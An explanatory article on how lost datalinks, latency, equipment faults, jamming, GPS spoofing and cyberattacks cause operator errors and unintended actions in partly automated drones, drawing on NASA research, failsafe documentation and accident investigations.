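# Human-machine interface failures in partly automated drones: lost datalinks, equipment faults, cyberattack and jamming

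## How a partly automated drone is controlled and what can disrupt it

A drone is an aircraft that flies with no pilot on board. ICAO's *Frequently Used Terms*, a glossary from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, covers aircraft ranging from those a person controls fully from somewhere else to those that fly a pre-programmed route without anyone intervening. A partly automated drone is between the two. Its own computer keeps it level, on course and at the right height, while a person at a control station, the operator, decides where it should go and what it should do there.

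Partly automated drones range from small quadcopters to the Global Hawk, a jet that weighs 6,700 kg. NASA has flown one of these drones over wildfires, US Customs and Border Protection has its own fleet, and armed forces use them for surveillance and strikes. The operator of a larger drone, or of any drone flying out of sight, is not on board and knows about the aircraft only what a radio link and screens provide. When the link or the screens fail, or someone interferes with them, the operator and the aircraft can end up acting on different information about the flight.

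Aviation rules, such as ICAO's definitions, call the person at the controls the "remote pilot" and reserve "operator" for the organization running the flight. In military documents and most everyday speech, "operator" means the person at the controls.

### The parts of the system

The central part of the drone is the autopilot, a computer that reads the sensors and adjusts the control surfaces or rotor speeds many times a second. The sensors typically include gyroscopes and accelerometers for attitude and motion, a barometer for height, a compass for heading, and a satellite-navigation receiver, often GPS, for position.

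The operator directs all this through the screens, controls and computers of the control station, which may be a tablet or a whole room. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a chapter from NASA's Ames Research Center on the human side of flying drones, Hobbs writes that the stations of sophisticated drones increasingly resemble industrial control rooms or offices. They often have keyboards, pull-down menus and point-and-click devices instead of a cockpit's dedicated switches. When air traffic controllers ask the pilot of NASA's Ikhana drone to highlight the aircraft on their radar, the pilot goes through seven steps with a trackball, compared with one step in a conventional cockpit.

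A datalink carries commands from the station to the drone and sends back video and telemetry, the drone's report of its own position, speed, mode and health. Near a ground antenna, the signal travels in a straight line, so hills or buildings can block it. Over longer distances, it travels through a communications satellite. The drone often relays the operator's voice radio to air traffic control, so losing the datalink can cut off that conversation too. One remote pilot whom Hobbs quotes lost the link and then realized that the crew did not have the controllers' phone number.

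Satellite navigation is separate from a satellite datalink, though the two are easily confused. An onboard receiver calculates the drone's position from the timing of faint signals that satellites broadcast to everyone. The receiver transmits nothing and needs no input from the operator. A drone that loses its datalink can therefore still fly an accurate route home. If it loses satellite navigation instead, it can still follow the operator's commands, but the operator no longer knows exactly where it is.

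*A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) adds servers and databases to the list of parts. These can hold flight paths, no-fly zones and stored telemetry, and an error in them can reach the aircraft without going through the operator.

### One command, up and back

Suppose the operator wants the drone to climb to 5,000 feet. She types the number and presses a key. A computer in the control station turns the entry into a message, and a transmitter sends it to the drone, directly or by satellite. The receiver on board decodes the message and passes it to the autopilot, which compares the new target with the height its sensors measure, opens the throttle and raises the nose. As the drone climbs, telemetry carries new sensor readings down to the control station, which updates the height on the screen.

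Latency is the time between sending a command and seeing its effect. Hobbs puts it at roughly a fifth of a second through a nearby antenna and a second or more by satellite. A hobbyist watching a model airplane from the field experiences only the delay in the command reaching the aircraft, because he sees the aircraft itself respond. An operator at a screen must also wait for data to come back, so the screen always shows what happened slightly earlier. During the round trip, the operator cannot tell whether a command is still on its way or never arrived.

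Designers put automation on board mainly because of these delays and the outages that affect every radio link. A pilot who keeps an aircraft level by hand makes small corrections continuously, each responding to the tilt left by the last. With a one-second delay, the tilt has changed by the time each correction arrives, and the next correction has to undo it. During an outage, no corrections arrive. An aircraft that depended on continuous input would be hard to fly by satellite and could not tolerate interruptions, so virtually every remotely piloted aircraft has some onboard automation.

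The autopilot does the fast work of keeping the aircraft stable, while the operator does the slower work of setting a height, choosing a mode, drawing a route and watching the result. Engineers call this supervisory control. It depends on the operator knowing what the automation is doing and what it will do next, which is a different skill from flying by hand.

Designers give the drone a lost-link procedure, a set of pre-programmed actions that starts once the datalink has been lost for a set time. The drone might climb to regain the signal or fly to a chosen point. The operator therefore supervises two plans at once, and the lost-link plan has no visible effect until the operator can no longer change it.

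In the 1980s, highly automated airline cockpits improved safety and efficiency, but pilots began to make data-entry errors and lose track of what the automation was doing. Hobbs sees some of the same problems in drones. He quotes a remote pilot who put an aircraft into a holding pattern, only for it to turn in the opposite direction to the one he wanted. He overrode it and ordered the hold again, and the aircraft did the same thing before he eventually redirected it. It is unclear from the account whether he had set up the hold wrongly or the software had a flaw, and the two can look identical to the operator.

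### What the operator loses by not being aboard

A pilot on board can hear hail on the fuselage, smell a fire, feel turbulence and see ice forming on the windshield, but a drone operator relies almost entirely on visual displays. Many of these show text and figures where a cockpit would have a dial. Hobbs compares the camera's narrow view to looking through a soda straw. One remote pilot complained that the display showed pitch and roll as digits, which made the trend hard to see, so the crew sometimes wrote the numbers down to keep track of what the aircraft was doing.

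More seriously, the remote pilot loses an independent check on the instruments. In a cockpit, a pilot can compare an instrument reading with the view outside, the sound of the engine and the feel of the seat. At a control station, the height, video and engine readings all arrive over a datalink and pass through the station's computers, so a single fault can corrupt several of them at once, or corrupt one and leave the pilot with nothing to check it against. Hobbs cites a press account of a remote pilot who, shortly before a crash, was apparently unaware that the aircraft was flying upside down.

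Some of this depends more on design than on distance. Hobbs expects an operator with a good traffic display to be more aware of nearby aircraft than a pilot who has only the window. He also suggests giving operators sound and touch cues, but says someone would first have to show that the benefit justifies the cost.

### The disruptions

A lost link is an interruption of the datalink that leaves the operator unable to command the drone, to see its state, or both. An operator may be able to watch a drone that no longer responds to commands, or command one whose condition he cannot see. The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024), which turns ICAO's international standard into national regulation, defines an interruption more precisely, as a temporary state in which the link is unavailable, discontinuous,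 too slow or lacking in integrity. This state counts as an interruption only until a set "decision time" runs out. Because the definition includes delay and poor integrity, a link can count as interrupted while the operator's screen still shows moving video.

Many datalinks are lost without any hostile action. Distance, terrain, an abrupt maneuver, a wrongly selected frequency or a disturbed cable can break the connection, and so can a security screen lock that shuts the operator out of the control station. As Hobbs remarks, the pilot of a conventional aircraft cannot accidentally disconnect the cockpit from the rest of the airplane.

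An equipment or software fault is a failure that nobody caused on purpose, such as a stuck throttle, a dead sensor, a frozen console or a programming error. The fault may be in the drone or on the ground. Technicians can work on ground faults during the flight, for example by rebooting a computer or tracing a bad cable.

Jamming drowns out a radio signal by transmitting strong noise on the frequencies the drone uses. Jamming the datalink causes a lost link. Jamming satellite navigation deprives the drone of its position fix, though commands and video may continue normally.

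Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real. Civil GPS signals are unencrypted, and Shrestha and colleagues explain that a receiver will follow a forged signal that is only slightly stronger than the real one. They call this easy to do, though steering the drone to a chosen location is harder than deceiving its receiver. An attacker can also spoof the datalink by jamming it until the drone and its controller lose their pairing, then connecting another controller.

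A cyberattack targets software or data. An attacker who replaces the firmware, the code built into the drone's components, can take complete control. Injected code can alter a sensor reading before the navigation software uses it, and an intruder in a database can change a flight path or switch off a no-fly zone. Other attacks gather information without interfering with the flight. In 2011, a virus infected the systems for Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in the United States and recorded the pilots' keystrokes.

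The categories overlap, since jamming causes lost links and tampered software can be mistaken for an ordinary fault. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists nearly all of them together as causes of failure, along with human error and "faulty human-machine interaction".

### What the operator meets

The operator sees symptoms on the screen, but the screen doesn't identify which of these causes produced them. Sorting failures by symptom is cruder than sorting them by cause, but more useful for understanding what operators do next.

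The display may go blank, in which case the operator at least knows that something is wrong. Operators sometimes get a warning first. Pilots told researchers that they take a "snowy" camera picture as a sign that they are about to lose the link.

The display may lag, showing the drone's state from a moment earlier. This makes the drone seem sluggish, and the operator's natural response is to repeat the command or give a larger one.

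The display may freeze, leaving the last picture or reading on screen after updates stop. In steady flight over open sea, a frozen picture can look much like a live one. Late and frozen displays both present stale information, meaning data or a stored plan that was once correct and remains in use after conditions have changed.

The display may keep updating and look plausible but still be wrong. Spoofed navigation is a particular problem because the autopilot steers by the same false position that the operator sees. The screen then shows the drone exactly on its route while the real aircraft drifts away from it, so agreement between the operator's map and the autopilot does not confirm the drone's position.

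Finally, a control may no longer perform its labeled function because a program has failed, the system has changed mode, or another station's settings have taken over. Hobbs's list of known design flaws in control stations includes poor indication of the current mode and controls that serve both a critical and a non-critical function. Such designs make mode errors more likely. A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the operator believes the system is in but is wrong in the actual mode.

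| Disruption | What changes in the system | What the operator may meet |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Commands, telemetry or both stop | Blank or frozen display; controls without effect |
| Equipment or software fault | A part of the drone or station stops or misbehaves | Any of the five symptoms |
| Jamming of the datalink | Noise covers commands or telemetry | Late, frozen or blank display; controls without effect |
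| Jamming of satellite navigation | The receiver loses its position fix | Missing or drifting position on an otherwise live display |
| Spoofing | A receiver accepts a false signal | False display that looks normal; controls without effect if an attacker has taken over |
| Cyberattack | An intruder changes software, data or commands | False display, controls that misbehave, or nothing unusual |

Operators have to read this table from right to left, which is harder because they must work back from the symptom to the cause. A blank screen can come from a hill blocking the signal, a loose cable, a screen lock or a jammer. Waiting may be the sensible response to a hill, but it may achieve nothing against a jammer, and a loose cable has to be reconnected.

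### How a disruption becomes a wrong action

Operators sometimes act wrongly, or fail to act, because they have bad information. In focus groups that Hobbs ran with two colleagues, a remote pilot described an aircraft that was supposed to level off at about 5,000 feet, but its throttle had stuck. He said that pilots in a cockpit can feel the airplane level off. Nothing in his control room sounded or felt different, and the datalink delayed the readings, so he could not tell that the aircraft was still climbing until it was 300 feet too high.

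In other cases the automation carries out an outdated instruction. Another crew began a flight with a valid lost-link procedure but did not update it as the aircraft moved on. If the link had failed at one point in the flight, the drone would have tried to fly through terrain to reach its next waypoint. The link held, and the next crew found the error when they took over. This was arguably as much a human omission as a failure of automation. But crews may need to update the procedure as often as every ten minutes, which is difficult when their attention is on the mission. An ordinary command can also become outdated. A brief turn toward rising ground is harmless if a second command follows, but the link may fail before the crew can send it.

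A lost connection is more serious when the drone is armed. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that carries its own warhead, could pursue a target the operator had selected even after losing the connection. This makes the weapon more resistant to jamming, but it also means the operator may be unable to call off an attack once the connection is gone.

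The operator and the automation can also conflict when the actions of both are reasonable. One pilot's drone kept losing its link. Each time, it turned for home, regained the signal and went back to its mission, burning fuel. The procedure worked as designed, but the pilot reasonably stopped the turning by setting the time-out to slightly less than the length of the whole mission. If the link had then been lost permanently early in the flight, the drone would have kept following its last command for most of the mission.

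A handover of control between two stations can produce the same kind of mismatch. During ground checks of one drone, the controlling station had the engine at idle and the parking brake on, while the receiving station had the power at 80 percent and the brake off. When the receiving station took control, the engine revved up and the aircraft jumped its chocks. The drone responded correctly to its new settings, but nobody had meant to make it move.

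### Unintended actions and unintended engagements

An unintended action is anything a drone does that its operator did not intend, whether the operator or the automation triggered it. Examples include the jump over the chocks and the first loss of a Global Hawk, which Hobbs reports happened because someone sent a flight-termination message by mistake. The term does not cover a bad plan that the drone carries out as ordered.

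An unintended engagement is a narrower and more serious event. It is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This definition comes from a Department of Defense directive, which also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The wording dates from January 2023 and may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes.

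An unarmed drone that strays and crashes has performed an unintended action, but not an unintended engagement. More importantly, a semi-autonomous weapon can work perfectly and still produce an unintended engagement. The directive defines such a weapon as one meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, and a false or stale display can lead the operator to select the wrong thing. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. Nothing has malfunctioned, but the order no longer matches the situation on the ground, and it is unclear whether the original decision still covers a search for individual tanks in the area.

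### The kinds of evidence

Analysis of delay and feedback can show in principle how a late signal affects control, but not how often it causes harm. Accident investigators can reconstruct a single flight in detail from recorded data and the control station itself, but they mostly see flights that ended badly. They would never have seen the stale route through terrain, because the next crew caught it. It is known only because a pilot described it to researchers, and pilots' reports depend on memory and willingness to admit mistakes. Databases also depend on people reporting what happened, and the US Army has acknowledged that its drone accident figures may be too low because units underreport.

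Simulator experiments can isolate one cause, such as a delay of known length, but the volunteers have nothing real at stake. Security tests prove that an attack is possible under the testers' conditions, which may be easier than those an attacker would face. Wartime jamming occurs on a scale that no laboratory would attempt, but observers often cannot examine the wreckage or trust either side's account. Rules and design guidance record what experts consider dangerous, though a rule is weak evidence that its remedy works.

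Accident files, simulator studies and pilots' accounts have different gaps, so a finding that appears in all three deserves more trust than one that appears in only one. Some questions had hardly any evidence when Hobbs wrote. He knew of no study of the human causes of lost links, and he found no published research on how best to keep operators aware of the state of their link.

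## Analysis of how late, missing or false signals lead to wrong actions

Analysts can reason forward from how a drone works to prove that a disruption can lead to a wrong action, even if no drone has yet crashed that way. They need records of real flights to find out how often the disruption has that effect.

### Late signals

By Hobbs's figures, a signal sent through a nearby ground antenna takes about 100 milliseconds in each direction, or 200 milliseconds for the round trip. Most of that time goes on processing the signal at each end, because radio waves cross the distance almost instantly. The round trip by satellite takes one second or more. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021), a study of how drones avoid other aircraft, allows for delays of 0.2 to 10 seconds.

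How much delay an operator can tolerate depends on how hard he tries to correct errors. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, reviewed experiments in which people used a control to cancel an error on a screen. The people adapted to whatever they were controlling, so the person and the machine together behaved in much the same way each time. The error shrank at a rate proportional to its size a moment earlier. McRuer and Krendel call this the crossover model, and its simplest form is one line:

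dx/dt = −ω · x(t − τ)

Here x is the error, such as the distance from the runway's centerline. The total delay τ is the time between an error arising and its correction taking effect. The crossover frequency ω, in radians per second, measures how hard the operator corrects. At ω = 1, the operator responds to a one-meter error by moving the drone back at one meter per second.

Suppose the drone is swinging from side to side across the centerline, and the operator orders it left at full rate when it reaches the far right. If the delay equals a quarter of a full back-and-forth cycle, the order takes effect as the drone crosses the centerline and carries it to the far left. The next order carries it just as far back, so the swings stay the same size. In the equation, this happens when ω times τ equals π/2, or about 1.57. The swings shrink below that value and grow above it.

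The table shows the limit for an operator who takes 0.3 seconds, a round figure, to see an error and respond. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture *Manual Control II* gives 0.1 to 0.25 seconds as typical, while McRuer and Krendel's examples range from 0.07 to 0.43 seconds, depending on what the person was controlling.

| Link | Round-trip delay | Total delay | Highest stable crossover frequency | Length of one full swing at the limit |
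|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pilot on board) | 0 s | 0.3 s | 5.2 rad/s | 1.2 s |
| Ground antenna | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 3.1 rad/s | 2.0 s |
| Satellite | 1.0 s | 1.3 s | 1.2 rad/s | 5.2 s |
| Slower satellite | 2.0 s | 2.3 s | 0.7 rad/s | 9.2 s |

The last row uses the delay that 18 Brazilian Air Force pilots faced in a simulator study (Rehder, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025, *Impact of communication delays on pilot workload and performance in RPAS landings*).

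At these limits the drone never stops swinging, so an operator would want to stay below them. In one of McRuer and Krendel's examples, the operator worked at 4.75 radians per second, a little over half the limit for the delay of 0.18 seconds. An operator who kept the same proportion could work at about 1.7 radians per second through a ground antenna and less than 0.7 by satellite.

In the same example, a skilled person can absorb little extra delay without changing technique. *Adaptive Control* (2024), an engineering text, defines the delay margin as the additional delay that makes a control loop unstable. Here it is 0.15 seconds, less than the round trip through a nearby antenna. A pilot who moved from a cockpit to a control station and kept correcting at 4.75 radians per second would therefore lose control even on the faster link, so he has to correct more slowly. This fits Hobbs's remark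 that delays of less than 100 milliseconds can affect tasks in which a person follows a moving target.

During landing, the operator has little time to correct slowly. Suppose a gust catches a drone three meters above the runway and it starts to sink at two meters per second, so that it will hit the ground in 1.5 seconds. With a total delay of 0.5 seconds, the operator's correction arrives one second before impact. With a delay of 1.3 seconds, it arrives 0.2 seconds before impact, when the drone is 40 centimeters up. If the operator corrects harder to make up for the lost time, he raises the crossover frequency toward the limit, and the drone starts to porpoise.

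Air Force practice is consistent with this. According to Munguia's *SLR*, an article from the wing that flies the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, crews have used direct ground links for manual take-offs and landings because of the satellite delay. The service is moving to automatic take-off and landing, in which the crew supervises by satellite and the aircraft makes the fast corrections itself, so the link can't delay them. In July 2021 the 556th Test and Evaluation Squadron showed that the method was ready by taking off from one Nevada base with a crew at another.

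The crew can still intervene, but only through the satellite. A one-second delay matters much less when ordering the aircraft to break off the landing and climb away than when trying to fly the last few meters by hand. Few crews would have the practice to land by hand anyway. Munguia notes that most MQ-9 aircrew have never launched or landed a Reaper.

The model is valid only around the crossover frequency and fails for a sudden step, according to MathWorks, which sells engineering software that includes it. A gust just above the runway is close to a step, so the landing example above uses simple subtraction instead. The MIT lecture adds that the model assumes the operator pays perfect attention and responds in proportion to what he sees, and that it can't represent a change of strategy. That last limit matters because the safest strategy under delay is to make a small correction, wait to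 see the result, and only then make another. This strategy is slow but stable at almost any delay.

Other omissions make the limits in the table too generous, so they are best read as upper limits on continuous hand control. A pilot's stick typically sets the rate of roll, the roll changes the heading, and the heading moves the aircraft sideways, with each step adding lag. The delay on a real link also varies, and Hobbs notes that a variable delay is harder to handle than a constant one. McRuer and Krendel's subjects were well trained and highly motivated, and they gave the task their full attention.

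Video delay can worsen remote driving even without a human operator. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) tested a fixed program that steered by delayed video, with 30 runs at each of six delay settings and everything else held constant. Lane-keeping got worse as the delay grew, but not in proportion to it. Unlike a person, the program couldn't slow down or wait. Even so, people have trouble at similar delays. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), drivers of a ground robot first lost significant speed and accuracy between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

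An autopilot that holds height and course by itself removes most of this problem, but commands that arrive late or twice can still cause errors. Suppose a button switches a drone between following its route and circling. The operator presses it, sees no change for a second and presses again. Both presses reach the drone, so it ends up back on its route. Similarly, an operator who presses a "climb 100 feet" button three times while waiting for a response makes the drone climb 300 feet. Repeating a command to climb to 5,000 feet does no harm, because the target stays the same.

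Delay also disrupts speech, because the drone relays the operator's voice to air traffic control. An operator waiting for a gap in a busy conversation hears it late, and her own words also arrive late, when someone else may be talking. According to Hobbs, US aviation policy requires the average one-way voice delay to be less than 250 milliseconds, but a one-second round trip by satellite implies about 500 milliseconds each way.

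A late command is most dangerous when the situation it responds to has changed. If an approaching aircraft turns while the pilot's command is in transit, the commanded turn may take the drone toward the aircraft instead of away from it. US standards set the boundary for staying "well clear" of other traffic at roughly 35 seconds before the closest approach. A 10-second round-trip signal delay uses up more than a quarter of that time, not counting the time the pilot takes to decide.

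Tabassum and Bai ask how long a drone can safely wait for its pilot before evading another aircraft by itself. They model the encounter as a Markov decision process, a method that finds the best choice in each situation from the probabilities of what happens next. They describe each situation with six numbers, covering the distance between the aircraft, their vertical closing speed, and the other aircraft's speed and heading. Every second, the drone either waits or evades, while the other aircraft may turn, climb, descend or change speed with probabilities that they chose. The solution gives the safe waiting time for each situation.

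In 10,000 simulated encounters, drones that waited according to this map had no near mid-air collisions and used pilots' commands 15.81 percent more than drones relying on the onboard system alone. A second program blended each late command with the onboard computer's own solution, and followed the pilot's preferred approach in 84 percent of cases. In the other 16 percent, the drone departed from what its pilot wanted, which could look exactly like a fault at the control station. The collision result depends on the assumed behavior of the other aircraft, and no real pilots took part.

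### Missing signals

Hobbs divides a lost link into three stages. First, the drone keeps following its last command while a timer runs. Second, the timer expires and the lost-link procedure starts. Third, the link returns and the operator takes control again, possibly with the controls in different positions from before. Because outages last anywhere from a few milliseconds to hours, many end before the timer expires.

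The drone must first detect that it has lost the link. Betaflight, software for small drones, treats more than 100 milliseconds without data as a loss of signal. The open-source autopilot ArduPilot has two timers for airplanes, a short one of 1.5 seconds and a long one of 20 seconds, according to documentation quoted by a user named Ian on its forum.

Neither timer helps if the autopilot cannot detect the loss. Most new receivers stop sending pulses when they lose the transmitter, but ArduPilot's documentation page *Radio Failsafe* warns that some cheap ones hold every control at its last position. This is more dangerous than sending no pulses, because the autopilot cannot tell that the pilot has lost control. The timer never starts, and the drone keeps following the last commands it received.

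A drone may also have more than one link and respond differently to losing each. According to ArcSky's *Failsafe*, a manual page for the company's X55 drone, the aircraft by default returns home if it loses the link to the handheld controller, but does nothing if it loses the link to the ground control station. An operator directing the flight from the ground station could wait a long time for the drone to return if nobody has changed that default.

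After the link drops, the drone keeps following its last command until the timer runs out, so every command has to be safe to follow for that long. Suppose a drone is flying at 50 meters per second, and the operator turns it toward a hillside 4 kilometers away. She means to turn it back in a few seconds, but the link drops first. With a 90-second timer, the drone hits the hillside after 80 seconds, before its lost-link procedure begins. With a 60-second timer, the procedure begins after 3 kilometers, which leaves the drone 1 kilometer in which to turn.

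The drone needs some of that kilometer to turn. Banked at 30 degrees at this speed, it follows a circle with a radius of about 440 meters. The timer therefore has to expire within about 71 seconds, while the drone is still at least 440 meters from the hillside. A 75-second timer expires before the impact but leaves only 250 meters, so the drone still crashes unless it can climb over the hill.

The arithmetic proves that a timer can be too long, but it doesn't give a crash rate. As an invented example, suppose that a link drops for more than 80 seconds once in every 1,000 flight hours, and that the drone spends 1 percent of its time pointed at nearby high ground. If the two are independent, they coincide once in 100,000 hours. If both figures are ten times higher, they coincide once in 1,000 hours. Multiplying the figures is too optimistic, though, because hills also block radio signals, so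 a drone that turns toward a hill may be more likely to lose its link there.

A short timer can make the drone turn back unnecessarily. If the same drone has a 10-second timer and loses its link for 40 seconds, it starts to turn for home 10 seconds into the outage and takes about 28 seconds to complete the half-circle. Two seconds later the link returns, and the operator has to turn the drone around again. The maneuver uses up about a minute of flight, though the outage would have done no harm in open sky. If the gap in coverage lies across the planned route, the drone will meet it again on the way back and may repeat the whole maneuver.

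Developers also worry about these false alarms. In *Copter GCS failsafe*, a discussion about ArduPilot, Mackay (2014) considered a proposal to react whenever a helicopter-type drone lost contact with its ground station for more than five seconds. He feared that it would cause unexpected returns or landings, because connecting a telemetry link and then disconnecting it would trigger the response.

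Repeated needless turn-backs give operators a good reason to lengthen the timer or block the procedure until the drone reaches a certain point. The pilot who set his time-out to just under the length of the whole mission did this. At 50 meters per second, a one-hour timer lets a drone fly 180 kilometers on its last command.

The best delay before the lost-link procedure starts varies during a flight. Hobbs suggests that the procedure may need to start within a few seconds near an airport, while elsewhere the drone can safely continue for much longer. Air traffic controllers may also ask a pilot to delay the procedure so that the drone keeps following an instruction they gave before the link failed. But the operator has to remember to change the setting back after each adjustment.

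Once the timer expires, safety depends on whether the stored procedure still fits the drone's situation. Suppose a drone takes off west of a 2,000-meter ridge, with instructions to fly straight back at 1,500 meters to a point near the airfield if it loses its link. This works while the drone stays west of the ridge. After 20 minutes, it has flown 60 kilometers and crossed the ridge at 2,500 meters. If it loses its link now, the unchanged procedure will fly it into the ridge, 500 meters below the top.

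The operator gets little help in noticing this, because the lost-link plan has no visible effect until the link is lost, when she can no longer change it. She has to check the plan deliberately, even though the link will probably not fail in the next ten minutes.

Frequent updates can also leave air traffic controllers with an outdated plan. Controllers need to know what a drone will do if it loses contact with its pilot, and Hobbs points out that a plan that changes throughout the flight is harder to present to them than a simple climb or turn. A controller who still has the previous version may clear other traffic into the drone's new path. This is worse if one fault cuts off several drones at once, as has happened.

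### Returning links, control transfers and mode errors

When a lost link returns, control passes from the automation back to a person whose switches may be in the wrong positions. In the forum thread *Expected mode after failsafe recovery*, a user describes an airplane that lost its radio link and went into its automatic failsafe. During the outage, someone moved the flight mode switch. When the radio signal came back, the autopilot detected the new switch position and changed mode, and the airplane crashed.

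The users disagreed about the remedy. One proposed that when the signal returns, the autopilot should keep flying home until the pilot moves the switch again. Another replied that the autopilot has to follow the switch, and that pilots shouldn't touch it until they are sure they have control. If the autopilot follows the switch immediately, a movement made during the outage takes effect when the signal returns, at a time the pilot didn't choose. If it waits for a new movement, the switch may show one mode while the drone flies in another.

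ArduPilot's documentation describes the latter mismatch. If a drone was in Loiter, a mode that holds its position, and the failsafe sent it home, it keeps going home after the link returns, even though the switch still points to Loiter. To get Loiter back, according to ArduPilot, the pilot has to move the switch to another position and back. Ian, the forum user, found this odd and asked whether he should flip a switch frantically until he regained control. Another user told him never to do anything frantically, and confirmed that the drone stays in its return mode until the pilot changes it.

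Lighted buttons can make this worse. Lucid Bots' *C1 Rev. E Flight Operations Bulletin*, a drone maker's notice to its customers, explains that after a failsafe clears, the drone stays in its failsafe mode even though the earlier Loiter button may still be lit. Pressing the lit button does nothing because the flight controller responds only to a change in the signal, so the pilot has to press a Loiter button that isn't lit. This makes sense to anyone who knows the electronics, but it reverses what a lit button means on almost every other machine.

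These are the conditions for a mode error. For example, if the operator believes the drone is still holding its position, he may see no need to clear the route home. He has remembered his training and the drone has followed its program, but the two don't match. More practice with the same misleading button could make the mistake more likely.

Transferring a drone between two control stations can also lead to a wrong action, even without an outage. A conventional airplane has one set of engine controls, or two that move together, but two control stations can have their throttles in different positions. The drone responds only to the station connected to it, so the mismatch has no effect until the transfer, when the drone carries out all the new station's settings at once. One aircraft jumped its chocks this way during ground checks.

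Hobbs describes three ways to transfer control from one station to another. A seamless transfer is instant, so any difference in settings takes effect immediately. In a "make before you break" transfer, both stations are connected for a while, so the crews have time to compare settings but can also send conflicting commands. In a "break before you make" transfer, the old station disconnects before the new one connects. For several seconds or longer, neither pilot can command the drone or speak to air traffic control through its radio, which amounts to a planned lost link. The US Federal Aviation Administration said in 2013 that it would not accept "break before you make" transfers for future flights in civil airspace.

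A long-endurance drone may pass between operators several times in one flight, and the risk of error adds up with each transfer. If each transfer had, for illustration, a 1 percent chance of passing on a wrong setting, six transfers would give a nearly 6 percent chance of at least one such error. A transfer also gives a new operator a chance to notice existing errors, as when a transfer exposed the stale route through terrain. Analysis alone can't settle whether additional transfers introduce more errors than they reveal.

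### False signals

A false position that looks plausible gives the operator no reason to doubt it. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating odds, evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. A blank screen is much more likely when the link has failed than when it is working. But if a spoofed map looks exactly like a true one, the odds of spoofing stay the same, however long or carefully the operator watches it.

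Suppose an attacker shifts the drone's reported position one meter to the right every second. The autopilot steers to keep the reported position on the planned route, so it moves the real drone to the left by the same amount. After ten minutes, the drone is 600 meters off course, but the map still shows it on the route.

An operator steering by hand would do no better. She sees the marker drift right and steers left, responding correctly to the display. But the drone was on its route until she steered it off. Each new correction takes it further away, and the more closely she keeps the marker on the line, the more closely the drone follows the attacker's false path. If the screen had been blank, she would have had nothing to correct and might have left the drone alone.

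A slow shift in the reported position is also hard to tell from the effect of weather. At 50 meters per second, the autopilot can move the drone sideways at one meter per second by turning the nose about one degree, which looks like a correction for a light crosswind. A large jump would be easier to catch. If the reported position moved 500 meters in one second, software could reject it, because the drone can fly only 50 meters in that time. An attacker who wants to avoid such a check has to shift the position gradually.

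Losing satellite navigation altogether can be less dangerous than receiving a false signal, even when it produces a larger position error. According to ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, the autopilot switches to dead reckoning after 20 seconds without GPS, estimating position from speed, heading and time. If the wind changes by 5 meters per second and the autopilot doesn't detect it, the estimate could be wrong by 3 kilometers after ten minutes, five times the error in the spoofing example. But the operator knows that the drone has lost GPS, so she can distrust the map, keep away from high ground and look for landmarks. If the receiver accepts a false signal, the 20-second timer never starts. This failsafe wouldn't catch the result either, because, according to the same page, it does not detect a drone flying too far away or about to hit the ground.

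An operator can detect a false satellite position by checking it against information that doesn't come from the satellite receiver. The camera might show a river where the map has a town, or a ground radar might place the drone somewhere else. The camera may show nothing useful over open sea or cloud. Extra screens don't help if they all display the same satellite position.

Encryption solves only part of this problem. *UAV Traffic Management* (Aissaoui, Deneuville and colleagues, 2022), a survey of communication security, concludes that commands, video and telemetry all need authentication, which proves who sent a message, and integrity, which shows that nobody has altered it. Secrecy matters less for safety, though an attacker who can read a drone's messages may be able to predict its path. The survey does not cover satellite navigation. If a drone's receiver accepts a false navigation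 signal, the operator will receive a false position even though the message is authenticated and unaltered.

A false position can cause an armed drone to carry out an unintended engagement. Suppose the system calculates a target's coordinates by adding the direction and distance to the object in the camera picture to the drone's own position. If that position is wrong by 600 meters, the coordinates will be too, even if the operator has picked out the right vehicle on the screen. A weapon that flies to those coordinates using its own accurate receiver would hit whatever is there. A laser-guided weapon would not be affected, because it follows a laser spot on the vehicle instead of using the coordinates.

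## Accident investigations of lost links and lost navigation

Accident investigators work backward from a failed flight, using logs from the drone and the control station, any wreckage, and interviews with those involved. A good log can establish what the drone did second by second, but it is much weaker evidence of what the operator saw and believed. An operator who has just lost an aircraft may not remember clearly either.

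According to *Accident and Serious Incident Reports* (2024), a page on the aviation-safety reference site SKYbrary, US investigators count a drone flight as an accident only if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if the aircraft weighs at least 300 pounds (136 kg) and sustains substantial damage. The European Union also counts aircraft that go missing. The American test would exclude a 25 kg drone that vanished off an Australian beach in 2016 and a Navy helicopter that strayed toward Washington in 2010 but landed undamaged.

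Hindsight is another problem. Once an investigator knows that a stored coordinate was wrong, the screen that would have shown the error seems the obvious one to check. Before the flight it was one of many, and the operator had no particular reason to open it. A single investigation also can't show how often other crews make the same mistake without consequences.

### The Vapor 55 at Ballina, 2016

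On September 27, 2016, a pilot was testing a Vapor 55, a small helicopter drone, over Lighthouse Beach at Ballina, New South Wales. The control station was a laptop with a joystick. The pilot flew by joystick for about seven minutes before the datalink dropped. The drone switched to its home mode, stopped responding to the joystick and headed for a point in the Coral Sea about 1,200 km to the north. Searchers never found it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Loss of control involving remotely piloted aircraft Pulse Aerospace Vapor 55* (2017) reconstructs the flight from data stored on the laptop.

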